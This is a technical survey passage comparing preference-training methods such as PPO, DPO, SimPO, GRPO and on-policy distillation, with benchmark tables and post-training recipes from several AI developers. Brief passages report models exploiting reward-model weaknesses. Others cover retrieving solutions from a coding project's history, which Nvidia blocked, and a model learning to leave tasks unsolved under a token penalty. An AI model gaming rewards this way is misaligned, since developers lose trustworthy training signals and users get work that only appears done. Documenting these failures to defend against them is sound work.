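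In dialogue, GPT-4 rated PPO's answers above DPO's in 42% of comparisons, below them in 30%, and equal in the rest. In the safety task, all three methods made the answers much safer, but only PPO also made them more helpful.

The code results are harder to interpret, though they look decisive. PPO's rewards and the labels for iterative DPO came from tests, so this part of the study doesn't show how PPO performs with a learned reward model. DPO's score of zero also looks like a failed run. After one pass over the data, the model wrote meaningless fragments of code, although the SFT model it started from could solve 15.2% of the problems. Other settings might have prevented this. PPO's advantage also depended on model size. With a 7-billion-parameter model, PPO solved 29.4% of the introductory APPS problems, slightly fewer than SFT alone (30.0%).

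### The same data for both methods

In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) used a broader set of tests, 11 benchmarks covering knowledge, reasoning, code, truthfulness, safety and following instructions. They started from a 13-billion-parameter Tülu 2 model that had been through SFT and averaged 56.8 on these benchmarks. For each of five datasets, they trained one copy of this model with DPO and another with PPO, which used a reward model fitted to the same comparisons.

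| Comparison data | DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Stack Exchange votes | 56.7 | 57.3 |
| Chatbot Arena (2023) | 54.7 | 55.9 |
| Anthropic's dialogue data | 57.8 | 57.9 |
| Nectar | 58.4 | 58.7 |
| UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 62.2 |

PPO led on every dataset, by 0.7 points on average, but the gap varied by category. PPO was 2.9 points better at code and 1.3 better at reasoning, but 2.5 points worse at truthfulness. It also led by 2.3 points on safety, but that lead came almost entirely from the Chatbot Arena data, where PPO scored 79.4 and DPO 67.3. On the other four datasets, DPO was marginally safer on average.

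PPO-trained models were far more likely than DPO-trained ones to write out their reasoning on maths problems, which may explain part of the gain in reasoning. PPO also scored higher with a newer model, Llama 3 8B, averaging 64.9 to DPO's 64.1.

Increasing the reward model's size from 13 to 70 billion parameters raised the average score of the best-of-16 answers by 4.2 points, but raised the PPO policy's average only from 62.2 to 62.8. Most of PPO's gain came from GSM8K, a school maths test, where accuracy rose from 53% to 58%. When Ivison and colleagues also took PPO's prompts from the GSM8K training set, accuracy reached 62%, compared with 46% before preference training. Ordinary DPO can't use these prompts because they have no preference labels.

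### DPO against SimPO on chat and instructions

The SimPO paper reported leads over DPO of about 4 to 6 points on AlpacaEval 2. Yang and colleagues found a much smaller difference when they trained Llama 3 8B Instruct on the ArmoRM-labelled version of UltraFeedback released with the SimPO paper. SimPO's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 25.9% and DPO's was 25.1%. On Arena-Hard, SimPO scored 30.0% and DPO 28.9%, with overlapping margins of error. DPO scored slightly higher, 34.0% against 33.8%, on IFEval, which tests instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit.

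These AlpacaEval scores are about half those reported in the SimPO paper with the same data. Even the starting model scored 13.5% here and 26.0% in the SimPO paper, so the two research groups must have generated or judged the answers differently. The difference between the groups is far larger than the difference between the methods, so comparing one paper's DPO score with another's SimPO score is unreliable.

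In *Margin Dynamics for Large Language Model Alignment*, Xu, Seyfioglu and Bouyarmane (2026) ran a larger comparison at Amazon. They trained three models on UltraFeedback, ran every preference method with five random seeds, and measured IFEval accuracy.

| Method | DeepSeek-R1 8B | Qwen3.5 9B | Ministral 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 63.1 | 59.8 | 70.3 |
| DPO | 65.1 | 60.6 | 71.9 |
| SimPO | 66.5 | 60.9 | 73.9 |
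| SimPO with label smoothing | 66.8 | 61.4 | 76.5 |
| ORPO | 52.6 | 51.2 | 49.5 |

SimPO scored higher than DPO on all three models, but by only 0.3 points on Qwen3.5. The researchers also added label smoothing, which treats each label as having a 5% chance of being wrong, so the loss stops rewarding a wider gap between the scores of the preferred and rejected responses past some point. It clearly helped only on Ministral. A program checks the answers, so SimPO's lead here can't come from an AI judge's bias toward a particular style.

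### A ranking that reverses with model size

*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) reports about 240 training runs that used shared code, which removes many accidental differences between methods. Li trained Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on preference pairs built from the model's own attempts at GSM8K training problems. The table shows percentage accuracy on the GSM8K test.

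| Method | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 19.6 | 31.2 | 10.7 | 75.8 |
| SFT | 34.0 | 54.4 | 18.4 | 76.4 |
| DPO | 34.0 | 49.1 | 14.4 | 83.9 |
| SimPO | 26.1 | 38.7 | 6.9 | 85.8 |
| GRPO variant | 32.5 | 58.0 | – | – |

When model size increased from 1.5 billion to 7 billion parameters, SimPO rose from last place among these methods to first, and SFT fell from the best offline method to the worst. Li concludes that results on small models do not predict results on larger ones.

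The scoring rule explains much of the reversal. These figures count an answer only if it appears in the required format, but Li also scored the answers with a lenient rule that accepts other formats. Under that rule, DPO came first at 7 billion parameters with 85.0%, followed by IPO (83.1%), KTO (82.5%), SimPO (81.0%) and SFT (80.3%). SimPO scored lower under the lenient rule than under the strict one. This can happen when a model gives the right number in the required format and then keeps writing, because the lenient rule may pick up a later number.

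Format also explains the strange results at 3 billion parameters. The starting model scored 10.7% under the strict rule but 62.9% under the lenient one. DPO raised its strict score but lowered its lenient score to 42.9%. Training improved the model's formatting but made it worse at getting the right number.

The 7-billion-parameter runs also differ from the main runs on smaller models because Li used low-rank adapters (LoRA) to save memory. LoRA leaves the original parameters fixed and trains a small number of added ones. It made little difference in a separate test at 3 billion parameters, but that test was weak because format failures dominated the scores. Li did not train the largest model without LoRA.

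SimPO's two-point lead over DPO at 7 billion parameters could also be due to chance. A bug gave every offline run the same data order, whatever its random seed. When Li fixed the bug and repeated the runs at 1.5 billion parameters, SimPO's accuracy dropped from 43.4% to an average of 38.7%. Li did not repeat the 7-billion-parameter runs.

All the models in Li's experiments had already gone through instruction tuning, so the results apply to further training on one kind of maths problem rather than to turning a base model into an assistant.

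### The setting that handicapped SimPO

Li ran SimPO with β = 0.1 and γ = 0.5. SimPO's target gap between the chosen and rejected answers in average log-probability per token is γ/β, which here is 0.5/0.1 = 5 nats (units of natural logarithm). To reach it, a typical token in the chosen answer would have to be e⁵, or about 148, times as likely as one in the rejected answer. Since no probability exceeds 1, the rejected answer's tokens would need an average probability below 0.7%. That is hardly possible when the same model wrote both answers to the same problem and they share much of their wording.

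The SimPO paper recommends a β at least twenty times as large as DPO's. Its best settings use a target gap of about 0.1 to 0.8 nats per token. The largest of these gaps corresponds to tokens in the chosen response being, on average, about 2.2 times as likely as tokens in the rejected one.

The small β also stops SimPO from concentrating on difficult pairs. The weight on a pair is σ(γ − β × gap). As the gap grows from 0 to 1 nat, the weight falls only from 0.62 to 0.60 with Li's settings, compared with 0.73 to 0.27 with β = 2 and γ = 1. Li's version therefore gives almost as much weight to pairs the model already ranks well as to pairs it ranks wrongly. SimPO had already collapsed in another group's test with the same β and number of passes over the data.

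Li says that the variants ran with their published default settings, but this is not true of SimPO. SimPO's poor results on the smaller models are therefore weak evidence against it. It is unclear why the same settings worked so well at 7 billion parameters.

### Twenty versions of DPO

Li also compared DPO with 19 other preference losses on models with 1.5 billion parameters, with five runs of each. Making 19 comparisons gives 19 chances of a lucky result, so Li required a p-value below 0.0026 instead of the usual 0.05. No method beat DPO by this standard, and only SimPO was significantly worse.

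This does not show that the losses are equally good. DPO averaged 49.8%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points between runs, so another method would have needed a lead of roughly six points to pass the test. ORPO led by 4.1 points and a method called DPOP by 3.9, so both failed. Still, these leads are several times larger than the effect of about one point that Li estimates for the loss. ORPO's lead may come from the SFT term in its loss, since SFT alone scored 54.4% in the main comparison.

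The methods scored almost the same on other tests. On MATH, a harder set of problems, five methods that had ranged over 19.3 points on GSM8K finished within 0.54 points of each other. On three tests of general reasoning, the trained models' averages were within 0.47 points of each other and within 0.3 points of the starting model's average. Training on GSM8K had barely affected general reasoning, so these tests could not have revealed a difference between the methods.

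### When accuracy means ranking

Xu, Seyfioglu and Bouyarmane also report a comparison on MATH in which DPO does much better than GRPO. They trained Qwen3-8B with LoRA on different numbers of examples.

| Method | 100 examples | 500 examples | 7,500 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 44% | 61% | 72% |
| GRPO | 49% | 70% | 48% |
| DPO | 67–71% | 74% | 78% |

These percentages show how often the model assigned a higher log-probability to a correct solution than to an incorrect one, not how many problems it solved. The researchers gave it one such pair for each of 100 held-out problems, so guessing would score 50%. DPO trains a model on almost exactly this task, whereas GRPO trains it to write correct solutions, which the test does not measure. With only 100 problems, DPO's 78% has a margin of error of about 8 points, so its lead over SFT is uncertain. Elsewhere the paper gives DPO a score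 of 93.8% on MATH, although the starting model could solve only 37% of the problems.

In the same kind of test with UltraFeedback, SimPO scored higher than DPO, but its lead depended on the starting model. Without a separate SFT stage, SimPO led by 5.8 points on the DeepSeek model and 5.0 on Ministral. After one pass of SFT on ordinary conversations, the leads shrank to 0.2 and 3.2 points, and every method scored close to 50%.

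### Does the loss matter less than the data and the base model?

All the preference losses train the model to score the chosen answer higher relative to the rejected one. The preference pairs determine what the model learns to prefer, and the losses differ mainly in how strongly each pair affects training and when that effect stops. If this is right, developers should expect larger gains from better data or a better base model than from a new loss.

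The best evidence that preference data affects scores more than the choice between DPO and PPO comes from Ivison and colleagues, who ran DPO on 14 datasets. The average score ranged from 51.5 with Chatbot Arena data from 2024 to 61.0 with UltraFeedback, a difference of 9.5 points. Switching from DPO to PPO never raised the average by more than 1.2 points. The Chatbot Arena data reduced the safety score from 91.8 to 58.1, apparently because the volunteers who voted often preferred more toxic answers. UltraFeedback has separate ratings for qualities such as helpfulness and honesty, and averaging them scored 0.7 points higher than using its single overall rating, which equals PPO's average gain over DPO.

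The base model also affected scores. Llama 3 8B averaged 61.3 after SFT alone, slightly above the older 13-billion-parameter model's average after DPO on the best dataset.

Xu and colleagues greatly improved DPO's safety results without changing its loss. When DPO started from a model fine-tuned on general instructions, the resulting model gave safe answers 55.4% of the time. Fine-tuning on safe answers before DPO raised this to 71.8%. Removing pairs in which both answers were unsafe raised it to 80.8%, and then removing those in which both were safe raised it to 95.8%. The last step also made the answers much less helpful, because the labels on those pairs showed which answer was more helpful.

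However, the range across datasets overstates how much a sensible choice of data can help, because it includes datasets that made the model worse. Nectar, the best alternative to UltraFeedback, reached 59.2 with DPO. Choosing UltraFeedback instead gained 1.8 points, not much more than the 1.2 points gained by then switching from DPO to PPO. A better algorithm can also compensate for poor data. In the safety experiment, PPO reached 99.5% from the original starting model, without the extra fine-tuning or filtering that DPO needed.

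The GRPO variant's 8.9-point lead over DPO on GSM8K is also too large to dismiss. But besides using a different loss, GRPO trains on answers the model generates during training, while offline DPO uses a fixed set collected beforehand. Online DPO, which also uses newly generated answers, has matched GRPO in other experiments, so the lead may come more from the new answers than from the loss.

That explanation works less well for code. Iterative DPO trained largely on the model's own programs, labeled by the same kind of tests that rewarded PPO. Yet the resulting model solved fewer APPS problems than the SFT model it started from, while the 34-billion-parameter PPO model solved more. The comparison is not perfectly even, because iterative DPO used a solution from the dataset whenever the model had found none. Still, it is the strongest evidence here that the training method can matter a lot.

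A poorly suited loss can also make a model much worse. ORPO had the highest average of the 20 methods in Li's maths experiment but scored 9 to 21 points below SFT on IFEval. In the Tülu 3 comparison, only length-normalised DPO improved on the starting model.

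## What developers use, and what each method costs

Developers rarely use only one method. Since 2024, their published recipes have often combined a reward model, DPO and reinforcement learning, each for a different purpose. Most of the computing power now goes to reinforcement learning on tasks such as coding rather than to training on preferences.

### From Llama 2 to DeepSeek-R1

*Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026) follows the change through the main published recipes. For Llama 2, released in July 2023, Meta kept InstructGPT's general plan but trained two reward models, one for helpfulness and one for safety. After SFT, it ran several rounds of rejection sampling followed by PPO. In rejection sampling, the model writes several answers to each prompt, and the developer fine-tunes it on the answer a reward model scores highest.

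A year later, Meta dropped PPO for Llama 3. In each of six rounds, it trained a reward model, sampled several answers per prompt, fine-tuned on the best ones and then ran DPO. Each round used the best models from the previous one. Meta avoided reinforcement learning but still had to train a reward model and generate new answers, which basic DPO doesn't require.

The open Tülu 3 recipe of November 2024 used DPO and reinforcement learning for different purposes. Lambert puts the stages at roughly a million examples for SFT, a million preference pairs for DPO and 10,000 prompts for RLVR. DPO mainly improved the model's performance in conversation, though it also helped with maths and code. The short RLVR stage then improved skills such as maths while preserving its other skills.

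DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, made reinforcement learning the main stage. DeepSeek first applied GRPO directly to a base model, without SFT, to produce a model called R1-Zero. It then built R1 in four steps:

1. It fine-tuned the base model on more than 100,000 filtered samples of R1-Zero's reasoning.
2. It ran reinforcement learning on reasoning problems until performance levelled off.
3. It sampled answers from the resulting model, filtered them and fine-tuned on about 800,000 examples, a quarter of them general requests.
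4. It ran a final round of reinforcement learning that combined automatic checks on reasoning problems with reward models for general preferences.

Preferences entered R1's training mostly at the end, to polish a model that had learned to reason from automatic checks.

### Where developers still use direct methods

According to Lambert, the training of several open models from 2025 included a DPO stage. Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3 were trained with DPO on written reasoning after SFT. Olmo 3's DPO data paired answers from a strong model with answers from a much weaker one, following the idea behind delta learning, and its training finished with RLVR. Training for Liquid AI's LFM2 also finished with RLVR, after length-normalised DPO on partly fresh data.

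Lambert describes a single offline stage in the training of Nemotron 3, released in December 2025, that combined DPO with binary classifier optimisation, which, like KTO, learns from answers labelled individually as good or bad. A generative reward model scored the data. DPO was probably a supporting step, since Nvidia's summary in *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) mentions only SFT and large-scale reinforcement learning. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) likewise describes post-training for the whole family as reinforcement learning in many environments.

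None of the recipes that Lambert and Timbers describe uses SimPO. The SimPO paper's experiments used models with at most 9 billion parameters. SimPO's idea of averaging over tokens is more widely used than SimPO itself, through length-normalised DPO.

### Merging specialists by on-policy distillation

By 2026, developers wanted one model to solve maths problems, write software, search the web and hold a conversation. When all these skills are trained in one run, improving one can make another worse, which Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) calls a "see-saw" effect. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) adds that when there are many kinds of task, each batch contains only a few examples of each kind, so the model gets a weak training signal for each.

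Many developers now train a separate specialist for each area and then merge the specialists into one model by on-policy distillation. This also lets separate teams work in parallel. The usual procedure is as follows:

1. The developer fine-tunes a base model on general examples. This model becomes the student.
2. The developer trains specialist models, called teachers, usually with SFT and reinforcement learning on one area each.
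3. The student writes an answer to a prompt, for instance a maths problem.
4. The maths teacher reads this answer and computes the probability it would have given to each token. It does not write an answer of its own.
5. An update makes a token more likely if the teacher gave it a higher probability than the student did, and less likely if the teacher gave it a lower one.
6. The student writes new answers, and the cycle repeats.

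In MiMo-V2-Flash and Nemotron 3 Ultra, each token's advantage is

log[π_teacher(token) / π_student(token)]

In the three-answer example, suppose each answer is a single token. The student starts at (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), and the teacher is the best policy at β = 1, (0.28, 0.38, 0.34). If the student writes A, the advantage is log(0.28/0.6) = −0.77, computed from unrounded probabilities. The advantage is 0.23 for B and 1.23 for C. The student learns to write A less often and C more often, without anyone scoring either answer.

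The average advantage over the student's answers is −0.27, the negative of the student's KL divergence from the teacher. RLHF uses the same kind of divergence to keep a policy near its reference model, while distillation uses it to bring the student closer to a teacher. By DPO's derivation, maximising the RLHF objective is equivalent to minimising the KL divergence from the best policy for that objective. If a teacher had reached that policy, distillation would give the student the same target as RLHF, without a reward model. Real teachers fall short of it, so the student also learns their faults.

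Distillation gives feedback on every token, while ordinary reinforcement learning often gives one reward for a whole answer. This feedback can still be noisy. In the example, it is −0.77, 0.23 or 1.23, depending on which token is sampled. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that estimates from single sampled tokens often made training unstable, so DeepSeek compares the student's and the teacher's probabilities for every token in the vocabulary.

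*Micius-Flash* (2026) describes a compromise that needs fewer resources: it keeps the teacher's 32 most likely tokens and groups the rest into one category. It also reverses the KL divergence, averaging over the teacher's probabilities instead of the student's. The loss is then large when the student gives a very low probability to a token that the teacher rates as likely.

Xiaomi compared the student before and after distillation with the best teacher for each benchmark. On some benchmarks the student was its own teacher, because no specialist scored higher than it did. The table shows some of the results.

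| Benchmark | Student before | Best teacher | Student after |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition maths) | 89.3 | 93.9 | 94.1 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 77.5 | 82.6 | 83.2 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | 67.8 | 74.2 | 73.4 |
| BrowseComp (web research) | 42.5 | 51.7 | 45.4 |
| Arena-Hard, difficult prompts | 50.0 | 50.0 (itself) | 54.1 |
| Arena-Hard, creative writing | 90.1 | 90.1 (itself) | 86.2 |

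The student beat the best teacher on eight of the twelve benchmarks in the full comparison. But it closed only about a third of the gap with the web-research teacher, and its creative writing got worse, so Xiaomi overstates the results when it claims that the method preserves the strongest teacher's performance in every area.

### How widely the method has spread

According to the RLHF Book's *Lecture 5*, Alibaba used a version of on-policy distillation for its smaller Qwen 3 models in 2025, before MiMo-V2-Flash. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash report was the first to document the current approach, which uses several specialist teachers.

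For V3.2, in December 2025, DeepSeek trained six specialists, fine-tuned one model on their answers and then ran GRPO on a mixture of tasks. For V4, it replaced the mixed GRPO stage with distillation from more than ten teachers. Nvidia also used more than ten teachers for Nemotron 3 Ultra. It distilled twice, and trained some of the second round's teachers from the first round's student. According to Lambert, Kimi K3 had nine teachers. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) lists Nemotron-Cascade 2 and KAT-Coder-V2 as further examples.

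Some developers combine distillation with an older sequence of stages. *GLM-5* (2026) describes reinforcement learning first on reasoning, then on tasks for agents, and then on general behaviour to match human style. Distillation across these stages comes last, to restore abilities the model lost during them. Microsoft merged the three specialist models behind MAI-Thinking-1 by fine-tuning on their written reasoning, then ran more reinforcement learning. Lambert and Timbers found no mention of on-policy distillation for Kimi K2.5, released in the same month as MiMo-V2-Flash.

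### Where preferences still enter

Developers still need judgements for qualities that a program cannot check, such as whether advice is tactful.

Nemotron 3 Ultra learned preferences mainly by distillation from one of its teacher models, which Nvidia trained for chat with several rounds of RLHF. The teacher was trained against a generative reward model, which compares two answers and can follow principles written in its prompt, so the developers could change the principles without retraining it. Nvidia had observed that larger policies increasingly exploited weaknesses in the reward model, especially when the reward model was smaller, so it built this one from Ultra itself. After each round, the developers tested the policy for weaknesses and collected data to address them.

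Nvidia also used preferences in other parts of the same recipe. Before reinforcement learning, it had another model, GLM-5, write several replies in practice conversations and used a reward model to choose the best for SFT. It also included RLHF data when training the teacher for instruction following and factual accuracy, to keep that teacher from becoming too specialised.

For tasks that a program cannot easily check, DeepSeek-V4 replaces reward models that output only a number with rubrics and a generative reward model. The policy itself serves as this reward model, and reinforcement learning trains it both to answer and to judge answers. DeepSeek reports that this needs only a small, varied set of human annotations, because the model can apply its own reasoning to new cases. However, a model that judges its own answers may overlook the mistakes it tends to make.

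Both companies therefore still use something close to RLHF, with an AI judge that reasons about each answer. People influence the result through principles, rubrics and a limited number of labels instead of hundreds of thousands of direct comparisons.

### Memory, answers and labels

A common rule of thumb is that training a model takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, because the computer also stores gradients and the optimiser's running averages. A frozen model takes about 2 bytes per parameter. The table applies this rule to models with 8 billion parameters. The estimates leave out the memory for intermediate calculations and for any extra copies of the model that generate text.

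| Method | Models in use | Approximate memory | New answers during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Policy, value network, reference model, reward model | 288 GB | Yes |
| GRPO with a reward model | Policy, reference model, reward model | 160 GB | Yes, several per prompt |
| DPO | Policy, reference model | 144 GB | No |
| DPO with stored reference probabilities | Policy | 128 GB | No |
| SimPO | Policy | 128 GB | No |
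| On-policy distillation | Student, one teacher at a time | 144 GB | Yes |

Removing PPO's value network saves the most memory, because it is the only model trained besides the policy. Dropping DPO's reference model saves about 11% by this estimate, close to the 10% that SimPO's developers measured. Lambert's figure of about half would fit if only parameters were counted, since DPO holds two copies of the model and SimPO holds one.

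Generating new answers usually costs more than memory does. For Nemotron 3 Ultra, Nvidia sampled 16 answers to each prompt during GRPO but only one during distillation, because extra answers brought no benefit. A teacher can assess a single answer token by token, so distillation does not need GRPO's group of answers. This reduces sampling, but the developer must first train every teacher.

DPO, SimPO and a reward model can all learn from the same preference pairs, so their labels cost the same. Only DPO and SimPO need more labels to train on new answers, and AI judges have made those labels cheap. GPT-4o's labels for Tülu 3 cost about $10,000, far less than a large reinforcement learning run.

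### Engineering

DPO and SimPO run on much the same software as SFT. Reinforcement learning needs a system that generates answers, scores them and sends new parameters back to the machines generating the answers. Restarting an answer from the beginning after a hardware fault can distort the training, because short answers are more likely to finish before a fault occurs and so become too common in the data. DeepSeek's system instead saves each token as the model generates it and continues from the same place after an interruption.

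When distilling from many large teachers, storing each teacher's probabilities for a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens at every position would take too much space, so DeepSeek stores the teacher's last hidden state and recomputes the probabilities when it needs them. In the larger V4 model, a hidden state has 7,168 numbers, so this takes about one eighteenth of the space. DeepSeek also keeps the teachers' parameters in central storage and groups the training examples by teacher, so that it loads each teacher's output layer only once per batch.

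Tasks for agents need safe computing environments and rewards that the model cannot cheat. When Nvidia trained its software teacher model on real programming problems, a project's later history could still contain the correct solution. Nvidia deleted that history from the test environment and blocked commands that could download it again.

A badly chosen reward can also teach a model to leave tasks unsolved. Reflection penalised its model Beam for using unnecessary tokens. In *Reflection's Beam aims to undercut Chinese open models with fewer tokens*, Marshall (2026) quotes Reflection's chief technology officer, Ioannis Antonoglou, warning that a model trained naively this way "will just learn to not solve the task". Antonoglou said Beam needed a very large amount of reinforcement learning to become both brief and successful.

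### Reinforcement learning compared with pretraining

Lambert compares the GPU-hours that three models spent on pretraining and reinforcement learning.

| Model | Pretraining | Reinforcement learning | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) | 2.66 million | 0.14 million | About 5% |
| Beam (October 2026) | Under 4.1 million | About 7.1 million | Over 1.7 times |
| Inkling 2 Small (November 2026) | About 0.11 million | About 0.44 million | About 4 times |

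The ratio for Inkling 2 Small, from Thinking Machines, is less certain because Lambert had to estimate the number of GPUs used for pretraining. All three ratios overstate reinforcement learning's share of the actual calculations, but the change since R1 is very large.

The leading closed laboratories appear to have moved in the same direction. *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (Lambert, 2026) cites estimates by the research firm SemiAnalysis of how OpenAI and Anthropic, taken together, divide their computing. Between the first quarter of 2024 and the last quarter of 2026, pretraining falls from 67% of the total to 7%, while post-training, including reinforcement learning, rises from 5% to 55%. The figures for the later quarters are partly forecasts.

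Most of this reinforcement learning trains models to complete tasks. Beam's main run used 10,500 GPUs for four weeks and included more than 100 million attempts at tasks, which is at most about four minutes of GPU time per attempt. Including tests and experiments, Reflection started about 1.3 billion sandboxes, which are isolated computing environments where the model works. Xiaomi's data for training agents included 120,000 coding tasks and 150,000 search tasks.

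Agent tasks also take much longer than conversations. In one day of a Microsoft training run, the median software engineering attempt took 93 minutes and 249 turns, compared with 2 minutes and one turn for the median instruction-following attempt. Much of that time may go to running programs, so it doesn't directly measure GPU use, but it helps explain why training agents is so expensive.

The high compute figures mostly reflect a different kind of training, in which the model acts and a test or a grader assesses the result. An ordinary set of preference pairs cannot replace this training. The figures therefore do not show that developers have chosen RLHF over DPO for learning preferences.

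### Does DPO lead to the best model?

In 2026, Lambert judged that DPO can produce a solid model but not the best one. Lambert thinks it works well in recipes such as Olmo's, where the training data comes from many different models, but may help less in cleaner recipes. Most large laboratories have the engineering resources to use methods that can produce better models.

This fits the experiments in which training on fresh answers beat offline DPO. Lambert's account also deserves some weight because he helped develop several of the best-known models trained with DPO. But he presents these explanations as hypotheses, and the choices of large laboratories are indirect evidence of which method works better. A company that has already built a system for reinforcement learning on code can use it for preferences at little extra cost, even if DPO would do nearly as well. When Ivison and colleagues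 trained models with PPO and DPO on the same comparisons, PPO scored less than a point higher on average.

The judgement is most convincing for offline DPO as the last or only stage after SFT. It is less convincing for DPO on freshly generated answers, a method that came close to GRPO in Lanchantin and colleagues' tests, and for recipes such as Tülu 3, where DPO prepares a model for reinforcement learning. For a small team that wants a better chat model and has good preference pairs, the small expected gain from PPO may not justify its cost.

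It is harder to establish how the leading closed laboratories train their models. Lambert says that models such as ChatGPT and Claude go through many rounds of training, but their developers have not published the full details. According to *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Family, New Ways to Train Robots, Models Invoking Models*, OpenAI did not disclose the GPT-5.6 models' number of parameters, architecture or training methods in any detail. It did say that reinforcement learning rewarded reasoning that led to successful answers, and that the data included material from users and human trainers. The claim that the latest GPT models use distillation from specialists comes from Lambert, not OpenAI. These accounts do not establish whether OpenAI uses DPO at any stage, or how much its models still learn from people's comparisons.
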